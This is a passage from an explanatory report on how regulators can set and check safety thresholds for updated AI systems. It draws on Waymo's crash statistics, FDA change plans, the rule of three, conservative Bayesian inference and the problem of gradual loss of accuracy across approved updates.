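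The main objection to advance approval is that the maker both runs the test and decides whether its product has passed. Under an American change plan, the maker produces the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own files. If the maker later applies for some other change, it should include a summary of the updates it has made. The FDA doesn't intend to review again whether those updates were adequate if they followed the plan.

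Even an honest maker can get an inadequate version through testing by trying enough of them. If a version that is slightly too inaccurate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker tries 20 such versions, each on a fresh test set, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Using the same test set each time creates a different problem, because the engineers gradually learn what works on those particular images. The FDA asks makers how they will guard against this, but an outsider can't easily check. The review of radiology devices found that the public summaries described neither continuous performance monitoring nor the triggers for retraining. The FDA's adverse event database is unlikely to fill this gap because, as Afdideh and colleagues point out, a gradual decline in accuracy isn't a reportable event.

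The FDA can inspect a maker's records and punish a maker that departs from its plan, so the maker isn't entirely free to judge itself. Freezing also requires trusting the maker. Under Regulation No. 156, the carmaker first decides which updates matter enough to show the authority, and much of the evidence the authority then sees comes from the carmaker's own tests.

Much of the objection to advance approval would disappear if an independent laboratory kept the 2,500 X-rays, ran each new version on them and reported only whether it had passed. This would take days instead of months, and the laboratory could count the failed attempts and replace the images regularly. The German commission's scenario catalogue would be a similar arrangement for cars, but it would be harder to set up. Radiologists can usually agree on where a feeding tube ends, while nobody can list every situation a car may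 meet.

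## Can a tolerable failure rate be shown to be met?

A laboratory can test an X-ray program in days because the program makes enough mistakes to count. If it misses a tenth of misplaced feeding tubes, 500 X-rays of such tubes will reveal about 50 misses. A driverless car that exactly meets the EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would kill someone about once in 1,100 years of continuous driving. A regulator would therefore have very few deaths to count, even if the maker froze the software so that every hour on the road tested the same system.

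### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven for n hours and killed nobody. Its death rate may still be too high, because a dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while. If deaths occur independently and at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through n hours without one is e^(−λn). A regulator who wants 95% confidence can rule out any rate that would give such a clean record less than a 1-in-20 chance. The highest rate left is the one for which

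e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3.

With no failures in n units of exposure, whether hours or patients, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a program finds all 300 cancers in a sample, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%.

For a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the rule requires 30 million hours without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 34 years. One death raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, and a second raises it to 63 million.

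The rule can also fail systems that are safer than the limit requires. Over 30 million hours, a fleet twice as safe as required has a 78% chance of causing at least one death, and a fleet ten times as safe still has about a 25% chance.

The assumption that deaths occur independently and at a steady rate can also fail. Thirty million hours of driving in Phoenix are poor evidence of how a car handles snow. And cars with the same software face some dangers together. If a power cut switches off a city's traffic lights one evening, a fleet of 1,000 cars may cross thousands of dark junctions, but all those crossings come from a single power cut.

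### Why an improvement is harder to show

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) that a company would have to drive its driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

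A company that wants to show that its cars are better than human drivers needs far more miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the fleet's. The 1.645 gives 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives a fleet that really is better an 80% chance of passing. If the cars are 20% less deadly than human drivers, n comes to about 11 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the cars about 99. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 by about 10 in either direction, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to show up reliably. Over 275 million miles the expected numbers are 3.0 and 2.4, and nobody could tell the two apart.

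Demonstrating a 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles. A large improvement would require far fewer. The formula is unreliable when deaths are very few, but an exact calculation shows that about 580 million miles would probably be enough for cars that were 80% less deadly. Human drivers would cause about six deaths over that distance, and the company could pass with up to two deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before launch. They recommended that regulators start with pilot schemes, review the results on a schedule and adjust the safety requirements as they learn. They estimated that a reduction in injuries would be easier to demonstrate. A company could show a 20% reduction after 161 million miles, and one company has now driven well beyond that.

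### What Waymo's record shows

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) studied the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared the rate of each with a human rate based on police reports and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

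Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because the human data cover billions of miles.

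| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85–99% |

These results include everyone hurt in a crash, inside or outside the Waymo vehicle, regardless of fault. They also partly address the concern that a good average can hide poor results for one group. Waymo's cars were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

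Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from the crashes and mileage of passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. A robotaxi that crashed after 100 miles would be no worse than either of them, but a comparison based on crashes would make it look twice as bad.

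Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for the result to be statistically significant. By the rule of three, even 271.3 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the American average in 2013. "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," Philip Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. He thinks it will take a billion miles.

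Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by March, according to Quartz (2026), so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027 and a billion in early 2030. Reaching 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

### The dispute over the data

In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagreed, putting Waymo's rate of serious injuries at about a tenth of the human rate. In that article, one defender of the data agreed that the analysis would be more credible if it didn't come from Waymo, but said nobody else had taken on the work.

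*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even very minor crashes to the federal government, while people often don't report theirs to anybody. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reported the rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 68% lower. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction could be from about 60% to 76%.

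*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports an injury crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers, very close to Waymo's own result. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. The method probably favours human drivers, since it compares the crashes that Waymo should have reported with those that people did report. If San Francisco drivers are especially unlikely to report minor crashes, that could explain part of the weaker result there.

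The independent study answers the objection that only Waymo has vouched for its own safety, though the researchers still relied on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. Such descriptions can mislead, as Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* by having an AI model read the reports filed by all American operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit something else, but the model recognised only seven of these from the companies' descriptions. When Jang used the points of contact instead, automated vehicles were still far less likely than human drivers to be the one that ran into the back of another car.

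Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do, and that other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The second finding bears on Koopman and Widen's hypothetical taxis, which people keep rear-ending because the taxis brake for no visible reason.

Another criticism is that Waymo inflates the human crash rate. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The comparisons for airbags and serious injuries include no correction.

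Empty cars are a bigger problem. A taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Jang's method measures only how bad crashes are, so it can't show how often they happen. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This suggests that most of the improvement would remain if every taxi carried a passenger.

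Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes on freeways and crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 crashes reported between August 2025 and March 2026, describes a driver who tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo excludes crashes that don't touch its vehicle because police records don't count untouched human-driven cars either. So neither side's figures include vehicles that cause a crash without being touched, and a fleet that often stopped in awkward places could cause a lot of such crashes.

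The choice of cities matters because human crash rates differ so much between them. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the streets it uses in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. None of its cities has much snow, and Quartz notes the criticism that its cars drive only on urban roads that it has already mapped. The results support a claim about those streets, but they are weak evidence about mountain roads in winter.

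People also disagree about which human drivers Waymo should have to outperform. The organisation Impact NYC reported that Waymo had a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death than New York's existing for-hire cars. Miller, in the newsletter *Changing Lanes* (2026), quotes the finding and calls it wrong. The finding looks implausible given Waymo's current count of three such crashes. For the difference to be significant, New York's for-hire cars would need to have fewer than about one serious crash per 440 million miles, while Americans in general have about one road death per 90 million miles. Impact NYC may have counted crashes that Waymo leaves out. Waymo says that no public data would allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

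Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference. Nobody has a comparable figure for careful and competent drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. If such drivers did nearly all the driving, they would have to be in fewer than a fifth of the injury crashes to match Waymo's rate. That seems unlikely, since careful drivers also get hit by others.

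Other companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate per mile for any of them. A regulator that wants to enforce a per-mile limit must first require companies to report mileage.

### Less severe crashes as a proxy

If deaths are too rare to measure in time, a company can count more common events instead. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. Some of these collisions happened only in simulation, because the operator had taken over in time to prevent them.

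This approach assumes that minor and fatal crashes rise and fall together. The United States had about 70 reported road injuries for every road death in 2013. If the same ratio held for driverless cars, a fleet with 82% fewer injuries would also have 82% fewer deaths. But if the fleet's injury crashes were more than five and a half times as likely to kill as those of human drivers, it would cause more deaths than human drivers even though its injury rate made it look much safer.

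Waymo's record so far suggests the opposite, since serious injuries have fallen by more than injuries in general. The ratio could still differ for a machine because it has different kinds of crash. Jang found that driverless vehicles had unusually few single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turned across another's path. They may also make mistakes that a person rarely would. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Counting minor collisions would have done little to predict that.

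A company can avoid guessing the ratio by choosing a deliberately strict proxy. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe an example from an international standard on automatic emergency braking. The system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Most needless braking hurts nobody, so a system that meets this limit should cause far fewer crashes than the limit allows. However, showing that a system meets a stricter limit takes more testing.

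### Simulation weighted by exposure

Simulation lets a company test a dangerous situation thousands of times without waiting for it to happen. For each situation, Op den Camp and de Gelder would multiply how often it occurs on real roads by the chance that the system crashes and by the harm the crash would do. They would then add up the results to estimate the overall risk.

Suppose a car cuts in sharply on a wet road once every 50 hours. In simulation, the system crashes in one of every 100,000 such cases, and one in 200 of those crashes would kill somebody. This situation contributes 0.02 × 0.00001 × 0.005, or 10⁻⁹, deaths per hour, which is 1% of a limit of 10⁻⁷.

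The result depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real driving, so Op den Camp and de Gelder want companies to check the simulator against track and road tests. The result also depends on the list of situations being complete. Suppose the engineers have overlooked a situation that occurs once in a million hours and kills somebody one time in five. That situation alone adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, twice the whole limit. Road testing is a slow way to find it. If testers drive a million hours without meeting a new situation, the rule of three lets them conclude only that new ones occur less than about three times in a million hours.

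Waymo has also reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system avoids mistakes that people make. The test can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because the sample contains only crashes that humans had.

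### Splitting a failure into parts

Engineers can sometimes show that a failure is extremely rare without seeing it happen. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and radar both miss her, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. A tester would need about 300 million encounters without a failure to show this directly, but only about 30,000 to check each sensor.

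The reduction in testing depends entirely on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If one encounter in 100,000 takes place in spray so heavy that neither sensor works, the car misses at least one pedestrian in 100,000, a thousand times the calculated rate. Each sensor's test results could still look normal, since spray would account for only a tenth of its misses. Independence is harder to defend for software, because two programs trained on the same recordings may fail to recognise the same unusual pedestrian. To prove that joint failures are as rare as calculated, the tester would again have to count them over hundreds of millions of encounters.

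Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many proposals for reducing test mileage. They found that all of them had substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. A company can still combine them. For instance, it might use simulation to predict 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, then drive a few million miles on real roads to check that the prediction isn't badly wrong.

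### Which limits can be tested, and when

The table uses the rule of three for limits on a rate and Kalra and Paddock's figures for comparisons with American drivers.

| Limit | Evidence needed | When a company could have it |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic program misses at most 1% of cases | 300 cases with no misses | Before approval |
| Reported crashes are no more frequent than for human drivers | 1.6 million miles with no crashes | Before approval, with safety drivers |
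| Injuries are 20% lower than for human drivers | 161 million miles | After approval |
| At most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 30 million hours with no deaths | After years of service with a large fleet |
| Deaths are 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | Not yet |

Before approval, a regulator can test a diagnostic program's accuracy, a car's performance in chosen scenarios and its rate of minor crashes, but it can't expect direct proof about deaths. Britain refused to set a numerical target because too few miles had been driven. That objection is sound before approval, but it is weaker against a limit on injuries that companies must show they meet after launch. Waymo's record would satisfy such a limit on the American streets where it operates.

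Direct testing can't show that a system meets the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, since that would take three billion hours without a failure. For now, it also can't show that a system meets a crash rate based on "careful and competent" drivers. More robotaxi miles won't help, because the missing data are about human drivers. A government could start by measuring how much driving drunk and distracted people do, for example with random roadside breath tests and cameras in volunteers' cars.

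## Does a threshold still hold after the system changes?

Kalra and Paddock calculated their distances for a car that drives the same way from the first mile to the last. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis covers 5 million miles a week, a little more than Waymo's did in the spring of 2026, and the company releases new software every four weeks. Each version then drives 20 million miles. Driving 275 million miles without a death would take 55 weeks, and the fleet would go through almost 14 versions in that time. A version ten times as deadly as American drivers were in 2013 would still have about an 11% chance of killing nobody before it was replaced.

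Over twenty million miles, a version with Waymo's crash rate would have about 13 injury crashes, compared with 75 for human drivers, so that distance would be enough to show that each version was much safer than people. It would be much harder to tell whether a version was worse than the one before. If its crash rate were 50% higher, it would average 20 injury crashes, and a check with a 5% false alarm rate would miss the increase more than half the time.

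The faster a system changes, the less evidence there is about each version. If the fleet changed its software every night, each version would drive about 700,000 miles. If the fleet were 5,000 cars that each learned separately and changed every night, each version would drive about 140 miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles were also driven by many software versions. They are good evidence about how the company develops and tests software, and a regulator could reasonably expect the same methods to produce another safe version. But the strength of that inference depends on how many versions Waymo has released, as well as how far they drove. If 20 releases in a row have been acceptable, up to about one in seven future releases could still be unacceptable by the rule of three. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*,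 describe statistical models that treat old and new systems as products of the same development process. They warn that it is often hard to show that two pieces of software are similar enough for this.

### Replaying old drives on new software

A carmaker can test new software by feeding it camera and radar recordings from earlier drives and checking how it responds. Betschinske and colleagues report that this is common practice and can avoid a separate round of road tests for each software change. The company must have validated the replay and changed only the software, because a new camera, or the same camera mounted higher, would have produced different recordings. Recordings also become less relevant as traffic changes.

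In their guide to the EU's approval rules, Ciuffo and colleagues describe replaying entire trips to estimate the number and severity of the collisions a particular software version would have had. Engineers can also look for moments when the software came close to failing, then test variations of them in simulation.

Replaying entire trips is important because a new version may fail in new places. Suppose version 11 had 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles. The company replays the recordings of those crashes, and version 12 avoids 90 of them, so it looks ten times as safe. But the retraining has also made version 12 worse at judging the speed of cyclists on hills, which causes 95 new injury crashes over the same distance, for a total of 105. Replaying version 11's crashes would not reveal the new ones, because they would all happen in places where version 11 had no trouble.

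Even in complete recordings, the traffic doesn't react to what the new version does. If version 12 brakes where version 11 kept going, the van behind it carries on as before, and the engineers have to simulate what the van's driver would have done. A few seconds later, version 12 may be somewhere the original car never went, so the recorded images no longer match its view of the road. Replay is therefore better evidence about whether the new version recognises the same pedestrians than about how it drives.

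Medical programs are easier to test on past cases because a stored X-ray stays the same whatever the program does. How useful the old images are depends on the change. In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA sorted changes by whether they affect a program's performance, inputs or intended use. If a maker retrains an X-ray program on more images of the same kind, it can compare the two versions on stored images. If it adapts the program to a new type of scanner, it needs images from that scanner. If it extends the program to children, stored X-rays of adults are of little use.

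### Giving old evidence partial credit

Standard statistical methods assume that the chance of failure is the same in later use as in the test. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) point out in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that any change to a car or its surroundings therefore invalidates the old record. This is too strict if an update only corrects a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen. But if the company has retrained the driving model, assuming that the whole record carries over is too generous.

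Several researchers, many of them at City, University of London, have developed a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, but few assessors could justify such a detailed starting point. Under the conservative method, an assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The assessor works out the result for every starting point that fits those beliefs and uses the least favourable result.

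Littlewood and colleagues show how much a small doubt can matter. Suppose an old system fails once in 10,000 uses, and an assessor is 99% confident that its replacement is no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 1% represents a system that fails every time. The replacement's expected chance of failure is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001) × 0.99 ≈ 0.0101,

or about one in 100, which is a hundred times the old system's failure rate. A few successful tests would rule out a system that always fails, but it takes much longer to rule out less obvious faults.

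They also warn against using an assessor's beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one, even if the new one is certainly no worse. Suppose an old system fails either once in 10,000 uses or once in ten, and the assessor thinks these rates are equally likely. Engineers replace it with a system that is just as good in the first case and fails once in 1,000 uses in the second. The replacement then passes 100 tests. An assessor who starts from the old system's possible failure rates will conclude that the replacement fails about once in 10,000 uses, because a system that fails one time in ten would almost never pass 100 tests. But a system that fails once in 1,000 uses passes 100 tests about 90% of the time, so the tests are only weak evidence against that rate. The correct estimate is about five failures in 10,000 uses.

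Good evidence about the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. In one example from Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, confidence in the new version rises until the old one has handled about 500 million uses without a failure, and then falls. The assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. The new version could still be worse if the old one is excellent, and that case becomes more likely as the old version's failure-free record grows.

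The problem disappears under a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement. It requires the new version to be at least as safe as the old one with some probability φ, however safe the old version was. Engineers could defend this assumption if they added a second, independent shutdown system to a nuclear reactor. The reactor would then fail to shut down only if both systems failed, so every failure of the new arrangement would also have been a failure of the old one. The assumption is hard to defend for a retrained driving model, because retraining may change its behavior in any situation.

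Even under this assumption, the credit for old evidence has a ceiling. If the old version has an unlimited record without failures, the worst-case confidence in the new version is

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where n is the number of times people have used the new version without a failure and p is the highest acceptable chance of failure. The assessor must also have some initial confidence that each version meets a stricter limit, ε. When the new version has no record, n is zero and the formula gives φ. If φ is 90%, p is one in 1,000 and ε is one in 10,000, the new version needs about 830 uses without a failure to reach 95% confidence. Without any credit for the old version, it would need about 3,000.

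*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car whose software stays the same while the seasons change. In its invented example, 14% of the situations the car meets in autumn and winter are dangerous, compared with 9% in spring and summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the warmer months are no more dangerous. 1,000 winter situations without a failure then count for as much as about 120 summer ones. The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because a summer without failures is little evidence that the car is safe on ice. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

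If the same rate applied to the taxi fleet, which nobody has shown, 200 million miles driven by earlier versions would count as about 24 million for the next version. That would more than double the evidence from the next version's own 20 million miles, but the total of 44 million would still be far short of 275 million. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) likewise concludes that conservative Bayesian methods can provide enough confidence when the requirement is not extreme, but don't fully solve the problem of showing that failure rates are extremely low.

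### How approved updates can make a program worse

A program can also get worse through a series of updates that each pass their test, just as standards can slip when each new medical device only has to match the last one. If each version is allowed to be even half a percentage point worse than the previous one, performance can fall five points over ten updates, unless the maker must also compare each version with the original.

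Statisticians call this gradual loss "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, in which each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it is compared with. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a maker repeatedly proposing new versions of a diagnostic program. Under most of the policies they compared, a new version had to improve either sensitivity or specificity while losing less than five percentage points on the other.

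The table gives the program's sensitivity in three of their simulations. In the first, most proposals were slightly worse overall than the version in use. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. In the third, the maker retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of patients, and the figures are averages over the whole period.

| Policy | Worsening proposals, at the end | Rising and falling proposals, at the end | Growing data, average |
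|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve every update | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with a shared error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The first simulation was designed to produce bio-creep. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measure that got worse alternating from one proposal to the next. When proposals were compared with the last approved version, the program was updated almost nine times on average and lost about seven points on each measure. Comparing them with the original version prevented nearly all of this loss.

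Comparing proposals with the original program worked badly in the second simulation. The original caught only about 70% of cases, so when later versions reached 80%, a proposal that caught 75% could still pass easily. A fixed comparator protects patients from ending up much worse off than at the start, but it lets a maker give up later improvements. Comparing each proposal with every version approved so far guards against both losses.

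In the third simulation, never updating meant keeping the original program, which had learned from very few patients and caught only 57% of cases. Every policy that allowed updates eventually produced a program that caught about 95%. The stricter policies took longer to reach that level, so their average detection rates were lower. Feng and colleagues assumed rapid early improvement, and a mature product would probably gain less from retraining.

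A maker may propose a worse version innocently, because it wants the program to need fewer blood tests or because it fitted the new version too closely to its training data. Feng and colleagues also note that drug companies have sometimes changed products mainly for financial reasons, because competitors find it hard to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

Enforcing a narrow margin requires testing on many patients. Suppose two versions of a program are equally sensitive but disagree on 4% of the patients who have the disease. To have an 80% chance of proving with 95% confidence that the new version's sensitivity is less than half a percentage point lower, the maker would need about 10,000 patients with the disease. With a five-point margin, about 100 would be enough. This helps explain why makers prefer wide margins, and why it matters so much which version they compare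 with.

### Limiting the errors from repeated tests

Even when each update is compared with the right version, a bad one can pass by luck. If a maker tests 20 barely unacceptable versions, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing one, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A regulator can limit this risk by capping the chance of error across the whole series. Dividing a 5% cap equally among the 20 tests gives each a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing a bad version, which keeps the chance that any bad version passes just under 5%. But each test then needs about twice as many patients to recognise a good version as reliably as before.

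A fixed budget for bad approvals eventually runs out. The shared-budget policy in the table instead limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each new test uses part of the budget, which the maker gets back once the test is far enough in the past. In a variant of this policy, the maker can also gain budget by proving that a new version of the product is better than the current benchmark. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such policies can't control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that experts could thoroughly review the product every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

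These guarantees also depend on the patient population staying much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng and colleagues simulated a population that kept changing, so that different versions were best at different times. The shared-budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original program without updates. Some updates did better during the test but worse afterwards, as might happen if a maker tested a pneumonia program only during a flu epidemic.

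### Monitoring a new version and rolling it back

Tests before release will miss some faults, so a company also needs to watch each new version on the road. But checking the results every day creates a statistical problem. Betschinske and colleagues warn that extending a failed test in the hope of a better result gives a bad system extra chances to pass by luck. A sequential test has stopping rules that account for repeated checks from the start.

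The taxi fleet could use a sequential test to look for a doubling of its injury crash rate, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. After each day, the company would calculate how likely the crashes so far would be at the doubled rate, and divide this by how likely they would be at the old rate. It would stop using the new version if the result reached 20. For a version that is no worse than the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. After two weeks, or 10 million miles, 14 injury crashes would be enough to reach it, about twice the number expected at the old rate.

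A version that doubled the crash rate would set off the alarm after about 12 million miles on average, in the third week. By then it would have caused about eight more injury crashes than the old version. Deaths are too rare for this kind of test to detect an increase quickly.

A company can limit the damage by releasing an update to a few cars first. Suppose a fault injures somebody every 100,000 miles. If 5% of the taxis have the new version, two or three people will be hurt in the first week, compared with 50 if the whole fleet has it. A less obvious fault would probably not show up in so few cars.

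If an update goes wrong, the company can put the previous version back. In October 2021, Tesla released a test version of its driver-assistance software that gave false collision warnings and made some cars brake for no reason. Tesla returned the cars to the older software within about a day, then released a corrected version. The older version also has its own record, so after a rollback the company again has evidence about the software in use. Rolling back is a poor solution if the update corrected a more serious fault, because that fault would return.

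### Recent cases

Waymo's 2025 recalls show that software can quickly repair a fault across a fleet, but that the repair can be incomplete. In May the company recalled the software in 1,212 cars because they could run into gates, chains and similar barriers. It had already installed a correction in the whole fleet, so the recall mostly documented a completed repair.

In December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The school district in Austin, Texas, said at least five of the incidents there happened after Waymo had made changes intended to solve the problem. Waymo reported no injuries, so these incidents would not have affected its injury rate. A regulator who relied only on that rate would have seen no reason to act, although the cars were breaking a rule that protects children.

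Updates can also introduce serious faults into cars that don't drive themselves. In October 2025, some Jeep Wrangler hybrids lost power after an over-the-air update, some while people were driving them. The manufacturer withdrew the update and released a correction.

A system's performance can get worse without any update if its surroundings change. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and some cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and later said it was updating the software to account for widespread power cuts. Its earlier experience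 with single broken signals had not shown what would happen when hundreds of cars needed help at the same time.

In the best-known medical case, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis warning program in April 2020 because it was producing too many false alarms. The arrival of Covid-19 patients had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial infection. The program was locked, so its accuracy had fallen without any change to the software.

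### What happens to each kind of threshold

| Threshold | After an update or a change in conditions | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The limit is the same, but less of the evidence applies | Require results for each version, with limited credit for older ones |
| Comparison with humans | Human performance may have changed too | Update the human data, and don't relax the limit if people get worse |
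| Comparison with an earlier version | Small permitted losses can add up | Compare with the original and with the best version so far |
| ALARP | A safer version may become compulsory | Ask the company to justify any delay in installing it |
| Safety case | Some claims may no longer be true | Reopen every part that depends on what changed |

A fixed limit is the easiest to keep using after the system changes. One death per ten million hours means the same for version 12 as for version 1, although the company may no longer have enough evidence that it meets the limit. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles require the manufacturer to report to the approval authority every year and show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before launch. If the manufacturer releases a version every four weeks, a yearly report would cover 13 versions. If they all drove equally far,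 and 12 caused deaths at half the permitted rate and one at five times the permitted rate, the average would still be 15% below the limit. The regulator should therefore ask for the results of each version as well as the total.

A threshold based on human performance becomes stricter or looser as that performance changes, even if no one decides to change it. Suppose a car is 20% safer than human drivers when a regulator approves it, and human crash rates then fall by 3% a year as people buy cars with better automatic braking. After ten years, the same car would be about 8% more dangerous than a human driver. But when American road deaths per mile rose by about a fifth in 2020, a driverless car could have become that much more dangerous and still compared equally well with human drivers. People driving worse doesn't justify a looser standard for machines, so a regulator should let the standard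 tighten when people improve and hold it steady when they don't.

In medicine, using AI may change the performance of the doctors it is compared with. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the fall. If doctors do lose skill in this way, a program could appear to improve relative to them without finding any more disease. A regulator could avoid this by using doctors' results from before they had the program as a fixed benchmark.

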